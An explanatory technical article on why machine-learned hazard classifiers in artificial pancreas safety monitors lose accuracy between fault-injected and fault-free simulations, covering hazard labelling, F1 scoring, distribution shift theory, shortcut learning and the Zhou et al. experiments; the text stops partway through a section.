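# Why supervised safety classifiers lose accuracy between fault-free and faulty operation

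## What a safety monitor does and what its classifier learns from

A safety monitor is a program that watches a machine's sensor readings and control commands and raises an alarm before the machine does harm. Some monitors apply rules that experts wrote. Others use a classifier, a model that learns from recorded examples to sort situations into safe and unsafe. Its accuracy depends heavily on where those examples came from, and in particular on whether they were recorded during a fault, meaning a defect or an attack that makes a component or its software behave wrongly. A classifier trained on recordings made during faults (faulty data) can do poorly on recordings made without them (fault-free data), and vice versa. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) developed classifiers on simulated insulin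 treatment with faults and tested them on simulations without faults. The classifiers' F1, a common measure of accuracy, fell by at least 48.9%.

### From fault to harm

A controlled machine works in a loop. A sensor measures a physical process, a controller computes a command from the measurement, an actuator carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. The controller has only an estimate of the process, built from this feedback. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, calls this estimate a process model and gives an example of an incorrect one. A spacecraft's landing legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration registers as touchdown, and the computer disables the thruster while the craft is still in the air.

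The artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, has the same structure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these systems, describes the parts in *What is the pancreas?*: a sensor under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid around the cells, software that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers the insulin. The physical process is the patient's body, where food and exercise keep changing the glucose level. The sensor takes a reading every few minutes, according to *Artificial Pancreas*, a guide from the US government's diabetes institute (NIDDK). Insulin acts over hours, so the software also has to estimate "insulin on board", the insulin already delivered that has yet to act.

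A real defect shows how a fault spreads through this control loop. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns version 7.9 of the software in two Tandem Diabetes Care pumps. The defect appeared when a pump temporarily lost contact with its glucose sensor. If estimated glucose was above 255 mg/dL (guidelines put the normal range at 70 to 180) at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the glucose trend incorrectly, and the controller could then command too much or too little insulin. If it commands too much, the pump delivers the overdose, insulin on board builds up, and glucose falls until the patient is in a hazard, a state of the controlled system that can lead to an accident. The accident may be a seizure, loss of consciousness or death. Too little insulin leads to high glucose, tissue damage and, in extreme cases,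 death.

The overdose command in this story is an unsafe control action. Zhou and colleagues call a command issued at time t unsafe if it moves the system towards danger and the system then enters a hazardous state between t and t + T, where T is how long the command can affect the process. Whether a command is unsafe therefore depends on the system's state when the controller issues it. For example, disabling a thruster is fine on the ground, and raising the insulin rate is fine when glucose is high. In a slow process, a single bad command may do nothing. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues note in their extended study, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, that an artificial pancreas may have to issue unsafe commands for about 30 minutes before a hazard results.

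The delay between a fault and the resulting hazard gives a monitor time to act. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this delay averaged about three hours in an artificial pancreas running OpenAPS, an open-source controller, and 6.4 seconds in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The monitor sits between the controller and the actuator and reads the sensor data and the outgoing command. If it predicts that the command will lead to a hazard, it warns the user or substitutes a safer command. The extended study recommends putting the monitor as close to the actuator as possible, for instance inside the pump, so that fewer faults can arise after the check. The monitor should also be much simpler than the controller. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), explains that a simple program is easier to make highly reliable.

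A monitor in this position still misses some faults. False sensor readings mislead both the monitor and the controller, and Zhou and colleagues assume that other safeguards protect the sensor data. Checking the command also does not show whether the actuator carried it out. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* describes Insulet insulin pods in which a small tear in the tubing lets insulin leak inside the device. The controller may command the right dose, but the patient does not receive all of it, and in some cases no alarm sounds. By 17 April 2026, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries associated with the defect.

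### The label is the hazard

A classifier inside such a monitor has to predict hazards, and its training labels don't indicate whether a fault occurred. Each moment in a recording is labeled unsafe if a hazard follows, whatever the cause. In the 2021 study, the hazard could occur at any time before the simulation ended. The extended study used a shorter window, such as the time over which insulin acts.

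To find the hazards themselves, Zhou and colleagues used only the patient's glucose, G, in mg/dL, and a risk function from diabetes research:

risk(G) = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The function is zero near 112.5 mg/dL, about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and 22.5 at 50. The researchers averaged the risk separately for low and high readings over a window of about an hour. They marked the window as hazardous if the average was still rising and exceeded 5 for low readings or 9 for high readings.

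With labels made this way, faults and hazards often don't coincide. On one patient simulator, only 33.9% of the faults that Zhou and colleagues injected led to a hazard, and the share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% across the ten simulated patients. A perfect fault detector would have given a false warning of harm in about two-thirds of the runs. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard began before the fault, so the control software alone had put the patient in danger. Leveson allows for this in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, where accidents can arise from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. Fault-free recordings may therefore contain hazards.

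### Three ways to learn

A fully supervised classifier relies entirely on examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn which combinations of glucose, trend, insulin on board and command are dangerous. It needs many examples of both, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a fairly balanced set. When a combination is missing from the data, the classifier extrapolates.

A weakly supervised monitor, as Zhou and colleagues use the term, starts from rules that experts write. Under one such rule, keeping the insulin rate unchanged is unsafe when a patient's glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is above some limit and not falling. The experts leave the limit unspecified, and an algorithm sets it by threshold tightening, which moves the limit as close as possible to the hazardous examples while still covering them. The method needs recordings of hazardous situations but not a balanced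 set of safe and unsafe ones. It also needs experts who can write a complete set of rules, because tightening can't add a missing rule.

A one-class detector needs no recordings of hazards. It learns from normal or successful examples and flags whatever differs from them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes similar monitors that check the camera images going into a neural network. Some of these compress each image, rebuild it, and raise an alarm if the copy is poor, on the reasoning that a network rebuilds familiar images well. However, being unusual is an unreliable sign of danger because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, some data unlike the training set are harmless and some data just like it are not. In an artificial pancreas, such a detector could raise an alarm over a harmless fault and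 could miss a hazard that developed through ordinary-looking readings.

Few recordings of real faults are available for training or testing any of these methods. Ferreira and colleagues observe that training data cover a small part of what happens in the world and under-represent rare conditions. For example, the FDA lists 85 Mobi pumps in commerce with Tandem's defective software, and each would have recorded the fault only when a lost connection coincided with high glucose. Tandem began the recall on 27 February 2025 and phoned customers the next day. It instructed them to turn off automatic dosing immediately. Once someone finds a fault, it soon stops producing data, and nobody can provoke one in a patient to get more.

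Researchers therefore use fault injection, in which a program corrupts the controller's variables during a simulated run. Zhou and colleagues set variables to zero or to their limits, froze them, or added or subtracted errors, and they matched these fault types to FDA recalls. They chose the start times and durations at random. Their data can show what a given fault does to a simulated patient, but not how often real pumps fail that way.

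### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose that a monitor judges 1,000 stretches of operation, of which 100 lead to a hazard. The counts here are invented.

| | Hazard follows | No hazard follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 true positives | 45 false positives |
| No alarm | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of hazards that the monitor catches: 90 of 100, or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of harmless stretches that set off an alarm: 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Here it is 90 of 135, or 0.67, which is a good deal less impressive than the false positive rate might suggest. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

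F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

F1 does not use the 855 true negatives, and researchers favour it for that reason when hazards are rare. This monitor's accuracy, the share of all its judgements that are right, is 94.5%, but a monitor that never sounded an alarm would have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero. The drawback of F1 is that it changes with the base rate, the share of cases that are truly hazardous, even if the monitor's two error rates stay the same.

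Prediction complicates scoring because an alarm should come before the hazard. Zhou and colleagues count an alarm as correct if a hazard follows within a set tolerance window, and count a hazard as missed if no alarm came in the window before it. They also score a second way, splitting each run at the moment of the fault and giving one verdict for each part. On the same simulator, one of their neural networks had an F1 of 0.88 by the window method and 0.71 by the other, so F1 figures from different studies are comparable only if the scoring matches.

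Missed hazards and false alarms can both harm patients. The torn insulin pods are a case of missed hazards. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes a case of false alarms in another Tandem recall. Certain Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. These were the pumps' built-in alarms, not the experimental monitors of Zhou and colleagues, but any monitor that can stop treatment by itself could cause harm in the same way.

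### Two directions of transfer

A classifier can be trained on fault-free data and used during faulty operation, or the reverse. Both cases involve a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, but there is no reason to expect the same errors in both.

A working controller seldom raises the insulin rate while glucose is low and falling, so fault-free data contain few examples of that combination and few hazards of any kind. A classifier trained on these data has learned little about the combination when a fault produces it, and because nearly all its training examples were safe, its most likely error is to miss the hazard. Zhou and colleagues tested fault-free training only on expert rules with learned thresholds, not on fully supervised classifiers. With thresholds learned from fault-free data, the rules missed hazards in 9% of simulations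 in the 2021 study and 27% in the extended one.

Training on faulty data removes the shortage of hazards but creates other problems. Injected faults leave marks in the recordings, such as a frozen reading or a dose stuck at its maximum. If most hazards in the training data come with such marks, a classifier can score well by recognising the marks, and it may then miss a hazard that arises without a fault. It may also give false alarms, because a working controller can correct a glucose level that regularly led to harm under a faulty one. If hazards are rarer in fault-free operation, precision also falls, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

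Zhou and colleagues measured a fall in F1 of at least 48.9% from faulty data to fault-free data. F1 combines missed hazards with false alarms, so the figure alone does not show how much each contributed to the fall. It also does not measure how a classifier trained on fault-free operation would perform once a component fails.

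## Theory of why accuracy does not carry over to new conditions

The fall in F1 is better described as distribution shift than as overfitting, which is how Zhou and colleagues explain it. Strictly, overfitting is a gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. In fourfold cross-validation, Zhou and colleagues trained each classifier on three quarters of the faulty data and tested it on the remaining quarter. The three classifiers had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.88 on the held-out OpenAPS simulations, and any overfitting would already have lowered these scores. They fell further only when the test data came from a different source, the fault-free simulations.

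### What the usual precautions cover

A simple sum separates the two effects:

error in new conditions = training error + (held-out error − training error) + (error in new conditions − held-out error)

The first bracket is overfitting and the second is the drop in accuracy caused by the shift. Zhou and colleagues used cross-validation, dropout and early stopping. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. Early stopping ends training once error on a held-out set stops improving. Both are meant to shrink the first bracket, which cross-validation measures. None of the three uses data from the new conditions, so they can shrink the second bracket only by chance.

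In a small experiment in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) trained a network on part of a sine curve, with early stopping to prevent overfitting, and tested it beyond that part. Its mean squared error averaged 1.17, while a constant guess of zero would have had an error of at most 1.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be the monitor's inputs (glucose, its trend, insulin on board and the command) and y be whether a hazard follows. Conditions can change in three basic ways, and real changes usually combine them.

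Under covariate shift, some inputs x become more common and others less common, but the chance of a hazard given x stays the same. For example, a fault may keep raising the insulin rate while glucose is low. The fault makes this previously rare combination common, but it does not change how the patient's body responds to insulin.

Under label shift, the share of stretches that are hazardous changes, but hazardous and safe stretches each look the same as before. A developer might train a classifier on simulations in which half the stretches are hazardous, then install it in a pump where 1% are. Its F1 will fall and its risk estimates will be too high, but Bayes' rule gives the correct risk exactly. A reading that the classifier scores at 50% now carries a risk of 1%.

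Under concept shift, the same x leads to a different y. Suppose glucose is 75 mg/dL and falling slowly. A working controller cuts insulin over the next few readings, and glucose levels off. A controller whose glucose reading is stuck at 120 mg/dL keeps dosing, and glucose falls dangerously low. If the monitor reads the true glucose value, its input at the start is the same in both cases.

The labeling rule in the 2021 study probably created considerable concept shift by itself. The study labeled a moment unsafe if a hazard occurred at any later point in the run. A reading taken before the fault, while everything still worked, was therefore labeled unsafe if the fault later caused a hazard. The same reading in a fault-free run would usually be labeled safe, so a classifier trained on the faulty data could learn to raise alarms over ordinary readings. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how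 much each cause contributed to the fall in F1, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### A bound on error in a new domain

The best-known theoretical result on such transfers comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that assigns the labels. A developer trains a classifier h in a source domain S and uses it in a target domain T. The developer chose h from some class of classifiers, such as all neural networks of a given shape. For every h in the class,

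error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term error_S(h) is the share of source cases that h gets wrong, which cross-validation can estimate.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, counting only differences that classifiers in this class can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs, and measuring it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it separates them, the larger the divergence. When the estimate comes from a finite sample, the bound includes another term that shrinks as the sample grows.

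The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is large when the same inputs have different correct labels in the two domains, as happens under strong concept shift.

In a hypothetical case, a source error of 4%, a half-divergence of 20% and a λ of 5% would cap the target error at 29%, but the actual error might be 3%. A high bound is therefore not evidence of failure, although a high λ is. Since no classifier in the class can have a combined source and target error below λ, a λ of 30% and a source error of 4% imply a target error of at least 26%. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise concludes that a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target if the joint error is too large.

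The bound gives a safety monitor only a limited guarantee. Calculating λ requires labelled data from the target domain, which the developer usually lacks. The finite-sample version assumes independent samples, but successive readings from one patient aren't independent. The bound also covers only the overall error rate, which can be low even when recall is zero if hazards are rare. Swapping S and T leaves d and λ unchanged, so the bound can't show whether moving from faulty to fault-free data is worse than the reverse.

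### Conditions that never occur in the training data

A standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples. If an input makes up 1% of the training data but 5% of what the monitor will meet, each such example counts five times. In general the weight is

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new conditions) / (frequency of x in the training data)

With these weights, the average error on the training data equals the expected error in the new conditions if the labels still hold. The method fails when the denominator is zero, because there is no example to reweight, and is fragile when the denominator is small. If two recordings out of 100,000 have to represent 5% of future operation, each gets a weight of 2,500, and the classifier learns any peculiarity of those two recordings. Reweighting does not correct concept shift, because it leaves the old labels unchanged.

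The simplest case of missing data is a set of fault-free recordings without a single hazard. A classifier that always predicts "safe" makes no mistakes on this set, but its recall is zero once a component fails and hazards appear. Cross-validation can't expose the problem because every held-out part also lacks hazards. More recordings of the same kind or a larger network would not help. This is an extreme case, since fault-free data usually include a few hazards, as the OpenAPS simulations did. But a classifier trained on five hazards among 100,000 examples has little more to learn from.

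A subtler gap can open even when the fault-free data do contain hazards. Suppose that a healthy controller always cuts insulin when glucose is below 80. In the recordings, some patients fall below 60 anyway and come to harm, and nobody else does. Two classifiers fit these data perfectly:

- One ignores the command and raises an alarm whenever glucose is below 60.
- The other raises an alarm when glucose is below 60, and also when glucose is below 80 and the insulin rate is rising.

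The extra condition never applies in fault-free operation, because low glucose and rising insulin never occur together then. If a fault makes the controller raise insulin at a glucose of 75, the classifier that uses the command gives a warning at once. The other gives no warning until glucose has dropped below 60, which may be too late to prevent the harm. The two classifiers agree on every fault-free input. If they disagree on 30% of the faulty inputs, half of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence between the two domains is at least 30%.

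No amount of fault-free data can settle which of the two is right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a general result of this kind for measurements with random noise. Let two candidate processes differ by a typical amount ε within the range of the training data, let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let there be n measurements. For at least one of the two processes, the probability that a test identifies it correctly is no higher than

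Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit applies to any selection method that uses only those measurements, including cross-validation. If the processes differ by a hundredth of the noise level, 10,000 measurements allow a success rate of at most 69%. If they agree exactly, as the two classifiers do on fault-free data, then ε is zero and the limit is 50%, a coin toss, however large n is.

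Aguilar and colleagues also show that measurements from just outside the old range, where the processes begin to diverge, can distinguish between them. When the typical gap there is half the noise level, 36 measurements identify the right process 93% of the time. Fault injection supplies such data by forcing the controller to issue commands that it would never issue when working correctly. Without such data, the missing information has to come from another source. In one of Aguilar and colleagues' experiments, a neural network learned the sine function between −π and π to within 0.3%, but its error between π and 3π was 155.9%. An identical network that received the sine and cosine of x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs in effect supplied the information that the function repeats. An expert who writes a rule about rising insulin at low glucose adds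 knowledge in a similar way, so fewer numbers have to be estimated from the data.

### How neural networks extrapolate

Where the training data don't determine the answer, a classifier's output depends on how the model is built. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, and so do their linear functions. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that a ReLU network becomes linear in every direction far from the data, and that a ReLU classifier can become arbitrarily confident there, even when its answer is wrong.

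Other designs behave differently. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that networks with the S-shaped tanh or sigmoid functions, and with a single input and output, approach a constant outside the training range. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that the predictions of networks of unlimited width can grow without limit if the network lacks layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals within it. Including this step once keeps the predictions bounded. This would prevent absurdly large outputs in a control system, but the predictions could still be wrong.

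In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found instead that as images and text became less familiar, a network's predictions often moved towards the best prediction that does not depend on the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the mix of labels in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, but not for inputs deliberately altered to deceive the network. Kang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determine the output.

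If a hazard classifier behaves this way, its default prediction depends on the share of hazardous examples in its training data. If half are hazardous, the default is a risk of 50%, which may well trigger an alarm. If 1% are hazardous, the default is 1%, and the monitor raises no alarm just when its inputs become unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the penalties so that the default is the cautious answer. In one test they gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 4 for a wrong one and gave 0 for declining to answer. This approach has limits for a hazard monitor. If 1% of the examples are hazardous, a constant alarm is the best constant answer only if the penalty for a miss is more than 99 times the penalty for a false alarm, and if none are hazardous, no penalty is large enough.

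It is unclear how far these findings apply to a pancreas monitor, which reads a few numbers rather than an image. They matter mainly for classifiers trained on fault-free data and used during faults, when doses and glucose levels can go outside the range of the training data. They probably explain little of the fall in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured, because those classifiers were trained on runs with injected faults and then used on fault-free data. Runs with injected faults also contain normal operation before the fault starts, so most fault-free readings should lie within the range of the training data.

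### Reliance on incidental cues

Shortcut learning is a more likely contributor to that fall. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none in use. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. In a pancreas simulation, traces of injected faults, such as a frozen glucose reading, could be the spurious part if they reach the monitor.

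*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can rely on a spurious cue even without overfitting. In its model, each example consists of many inputs equal to +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two match, a relation known as exclusive-or (XOR), while a third input agrees with the label in nearly every example. A two-layer ReLU network receives fresh examples at every training step, so it has no fixed set to memorise. It still learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and zero where the cue is wrong. Without the cue, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the true relation.

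Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label alone, so a network has to combine them, but it can use the cue immediately. Detecting unsafe insulin commands is the same kind of problem, because a network has to combine the glucose level with the command, while a frozen reading is a cue by itself.

The proof requires an almost perfect cue, but injected faults are a weaker one, since about two-thirds of those in the OpenAPS simulations did no harm. Faults that set the insulin rate or the glucose value to its maximum come closer, because they led to hazards more often than most other types. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a cue that fails in a fixed share of examples, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true relation as well but retains the cue. A monitor that has learned both could detect some hazards in fault-free operation and still lose accuracy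 when the cue disappears.

Removing a shortcut from a trained network may be difficult. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found in experiments on image classifiers that the damage was spread across the whole network. The early layers mostly picked up the shortcut cue, while the later ones mostly lost the relevant features. The balance varied with the dataset and the network design, so the paper recommends against using a single repair for all networks.

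Incidental cues can also mislead a classifier that has only fault-free training data. In the example with the healthy controller, every patient who came to harm was receiving less insulin at the time. A classifier could therefore learn to predict danger only when insulin is cut. It would fit the fault-free data as well as the other two, but it would give no alarm during a fault that raised insulin at a glucose of 55.

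### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A model can still be accurate on inputs outside its training data. A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data are varied enough. A monitor that has learned to warn of high glucose from levels up to 300 mg/dL will probably be right to warn at 400 as well. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) derives conditions that guarantee correct extrapolation for more complicated relations. These conditions depend on how smooth the process that generates the data is, how far the new inputs lie outside the old range, and what the shift affects.

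Experiments show the same mixture of success and failure. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits had to classify printed ones. It did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8, and poorly on 6, 7 and 9, although it had not been trained on printed versions of any digit.

A control system can also stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that were very improbable given the training data, yet the pole stayed up and the cart stayed within its limits. Stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did cause failures. A monitor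 that gave an alarm for every unfamiliar movement would have caught those failures but also given many false alarms.

Familiar inputs can produce errors too. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch an image classifier's mistakes. They could simulate this detector because they knew which images came from outside the original dataset, and they tested it on 54 combinations of data and network. It did best when the new images showed kinds of object the classifier had no label for, since every answer on those images was wrong. Even then, in the median case, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

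## Fault-injection experiments on a simulated artificial pancreas

There are theoretical reasons to expect classifiers to lose accuracy in new conditions, but only experiments can show how much a particular system loses. The main experiment on shifts between faulty and fault-free operation is the 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues. They trained classifiers on faulty data and tested them on fault-free data. The usual warning about safety classifiers concerns the opposite shift, in which a component fails after a model has been trained only on normal operation. Zhou and colleagues tested only expert rules on that shift.

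### Simulated patients and their controllers

In each simulation, control software treats a mathematical model of a patient. Every five simulated minutes, the model produces a glucose reading, the software returns an insulin dose, and the model calculates how the dose changes glucose. Each run lasts 150 steps, or 12.5 simulated hours, and represents a night in which the patient goes to sleep after dinner and eats nothing more.

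The study paired each of two controllers with a different simulator. OpenAPS treated the ten patients in Glucosym, an open-source simulator that models real adults with type 1 diabetes. Basal-Bolus, a simpler controller, treated ten of the 30 virtual patients in the UVA-Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts as a substitute for certain preclinical trials. Basal-Bolus supplies steady background insulin according to body weight and adds a larger dose at meals. Each of the 20 patient profiles is a set of numbers for the simulator's equations, such as how quickly injected insulin reaches the blood and how strongly the patient's glucose responds to it.

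OpenAPS chooses a dose by predicting where glucose will settle. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, give the formula:

predicted glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board) + deviation

Insulin sensitivity is the drop in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. The deviation term corrects for recent readings that insulin alone does not explain. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL, insulin sensitivity is 40, half a unit of insulin is on board and the deviation is zero. The prediction is 90, so a controller with a target of 120 would not add insulin. If a fault adds 64 to the glucose value inside the controller, the prediction becomes 154, and the controller raises the insulin rate even though the patient's glucose is already falling toward 90.

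### The injected faults

Zhou and colleagues found that adverse events in simulated patients were too rare in fault-free runs to test a controller thoroughly, so they added a program that injects faults. The program corrupts either the glucose value that the controller uses or the insulin rate that the controller sends out, once per run and for a limited time.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, lists the exact values. It used seven faults for each variable: one held the variable at its last value, two added a fixed amount, two subtracted a fixed amount, and two set it to a maximum or a minimum. For glucose, the fixed amounts were 32 and 64 mg/dL, errors that can result from flipping a single bit in a stored number. The maximum was 175 and the minimum 80. Both are ordinary glucose values, so a simple check for impossible readings would not have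 caught them.

The number of runs follows from the design:

14 faults × 9 combinations of start time and duration × 7 starting glucose levels = 882 runs per patient

Ten patients make 8,820 runs per simulator. Across both simulators, this amounts to about 25 years of simulated treatment.

About 3,000 of the OpenAPS runs (33.9%) and about 3,500 of the Basal-Bolus runs (39.3%) contained a hazard according to the risk function described earlier. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues report dangerously low glucose in 30.6% of the OpenAPS runs and dangerously high glucose in only 3.4%. The Basal-Bolus runs were split much more evenly, at 21.0% and 18.5%. A classifier trained on the OpenAPS runs therefore learns about hazards mostly from insulin overdoses.

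For most fault types, longer faults caused more hazards, but setting the controller's glucose value to its maximum was harmful at almost any duration. In one example, faults that began in the middle of the night caused no hazards, perhaps because the patient's glucose had settled by then.

### How the researchers trained and scored the classifiers

The simplest classifier was a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether glucose is below a certain value. The second was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network that processes one set of inputs at a time. The third was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence of measurements in order and carries information forward from each step to the next. In the extended study, the researchers trained a separate model for each patient. That study's MLP had layers of 256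 and 128 units and used averaged inputs, while its LSTM had layers of 128 and 64 units and used the previous 30 minutes of data.

For comparison, the researchers ran a monitor made of expert rules with learned thresholds, which received the same kind of information as the classifiers. They injected the faults into variables inside the controller and assumed that the monitor's own sensor data were sound. A corrupted glucose value therefore should not have reached the monitor directly, though its effect on the insulin dose did. Any trace of a fault that a classifier could use was thus most likely a pattern in the insulin commands, such as a rate that stays at its limit for hours.

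The researchers used dropout, early stopping and fourfold cross-validation to guard against overfitting. But many of the runs were similar, which made cross-validation an easier test. They come in groups of seven that share a patient, a fault, a start time and a duration, and differ only in starting glucose. If the researchers divided the runs into four parts at random, a typical test run had four or five of its six near-duplicates in the training set. Every type of fault also appeared in both the training and test sets. The F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.88 on held-out OpenAPS runs therefore measure how well the classifiers recognised new examples of familiar faults, and are probably higher than they would be for unfamiliar ones.

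Even on familiar faults, the MLP in the extended study missed 56% of hazards on the UVA-Padova simulator, compared with 7% on the OpenAPS simulator. The LSTM missed 6% on each.

### From faulty data to fault-free data

The table sets out which moves the two studies tested.

| Monitor | Learned from | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, MLP and LSTM | Faulty data | Fault-free data | F1 at least 48.9% lower than on faulty data (2021) |
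| Expert rules with learned thresholds | Faulty data | Fault-free data | F1 3.9% lower than on faulty data (2021) |
| Expert rules with learned thresholds | Fault-free data | Faulty data | F1 of 0.83, against 0.96 with thresholds from faulty data (extended study) |
| Decision tree, MLP and LSTM | Fault-free data | Faulty data | Not tested |

The percentages in the first two rows are relative to the original F1. A classifier that scored 0.88 on faulty data would have fallen to 0.45 or lower. A rule monitor that scored 0.96, like the one in the extended study, would have fallen to about 0.92.

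Random variation between experiments is unlikely to account for a drop of this size. In the group's extended study, an LSTM had an F1 of 0.81 on the OpenAPS simulator. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022), from the same group, reports 0.93 on that simulator for an LSTM with the same layer sizes and 30-minute window. The difference of 0.12 is sizeable for what looks like the same model, but it is far less than half of the score.

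The drop is harder to explain because the 2021 study gives only the minimum for the group of classifiers, without separate F1 scores for the tree, the MLP and the LSTM on fault-free data. It also does not split the loss into missed hazards and false alarms, or give the share of fault-free cases that were truly hazardous.

The decision tree also lost about half of its F1 or more, which narrows down the causes a little. Outside its training data, a tree gives the output of whichever leaf the input falls into, so it doesn't extrapolate linearly as a ReLU network does. The main cause is therefore probably something that affects all three models. Two candidates are the labelling rule, which marked ordinary readings before a fault as unsafe if harm came later, and the rarity of hazards in fault-free runs.

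A change in the kind of hazard may also have contributed to the loss of accuracy. In their testbed paper, Zhou and colleagues ran OpenAPS without faults on profiles estimated from real patients. Glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 3.95% of the time and below 70 for 2.56%. These departures are milder than the hazards in the 2021 study, and the patients were different. Still, they suggest that high glucose is a larger part of the problem without faults than with them, since about nine in ten of the hazardous OpenAPS runs with faults involved low glucose. A classifier trained on those runs would have had few examples of high-glucose hazards to learn from, whereas the expert rules cover both kinds regardless of the number of examples.

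The fault-free test may also have been small. A run without a fault has no fault type, start time or duration to vary, so unless the researchers varied something else, ten patients and seven starting glucose levels give only 70 different runs per simulator. (UVA-Padova adds random noise to its sensor readings, so repeated runs would differ slightly.) If only a handful of these runs contained hazards, a few mistakes would change F1 a lot. The hazards may also have come mostly from one or two patients. The extended study mentions a patient who had more hazards with no injected fault than with a fault that lowered the insulin rate.

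The rule monitor's loss of 3.9% shows that one monitor could be accurate in both conditions. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a single rule set did well in both domains, so the faulty and fault-free simulations can't have required very different decisions, at least from a monitor of that form. The small loss doesn't show that the rules were less sensitive to the change in every respect, because a monitor that starts with few false alarms also loses less F1 when hazards become rare. On the OpenAPS simulator in the extended study, the rule monitor had a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2% for the MLP and 4% for the LSTM.

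Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of a different shift on the same simulators. They trained an MLP and an LSTM on clean data, then added random noise to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation no larger than that of the readings. On the OpenAPS simulator, the LSTM's F1 fell by 36.8% and the MLP's by 9.1%. In contrast, the change from faulty to fault-free data lowered every classifier's F1 by at least 48.9%, which again suggests a cause outside the design of any single model.

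### From fault-free data to faulty data

The researchers also tested a monitor that kept the expert rules but replaced their thresholds with ones learned from fault-free data. They ran it on simulations with faults, and in the 2021 study it missed hazards in 9% of simulations.

The extended study found a larger effect and reported it in more detail.

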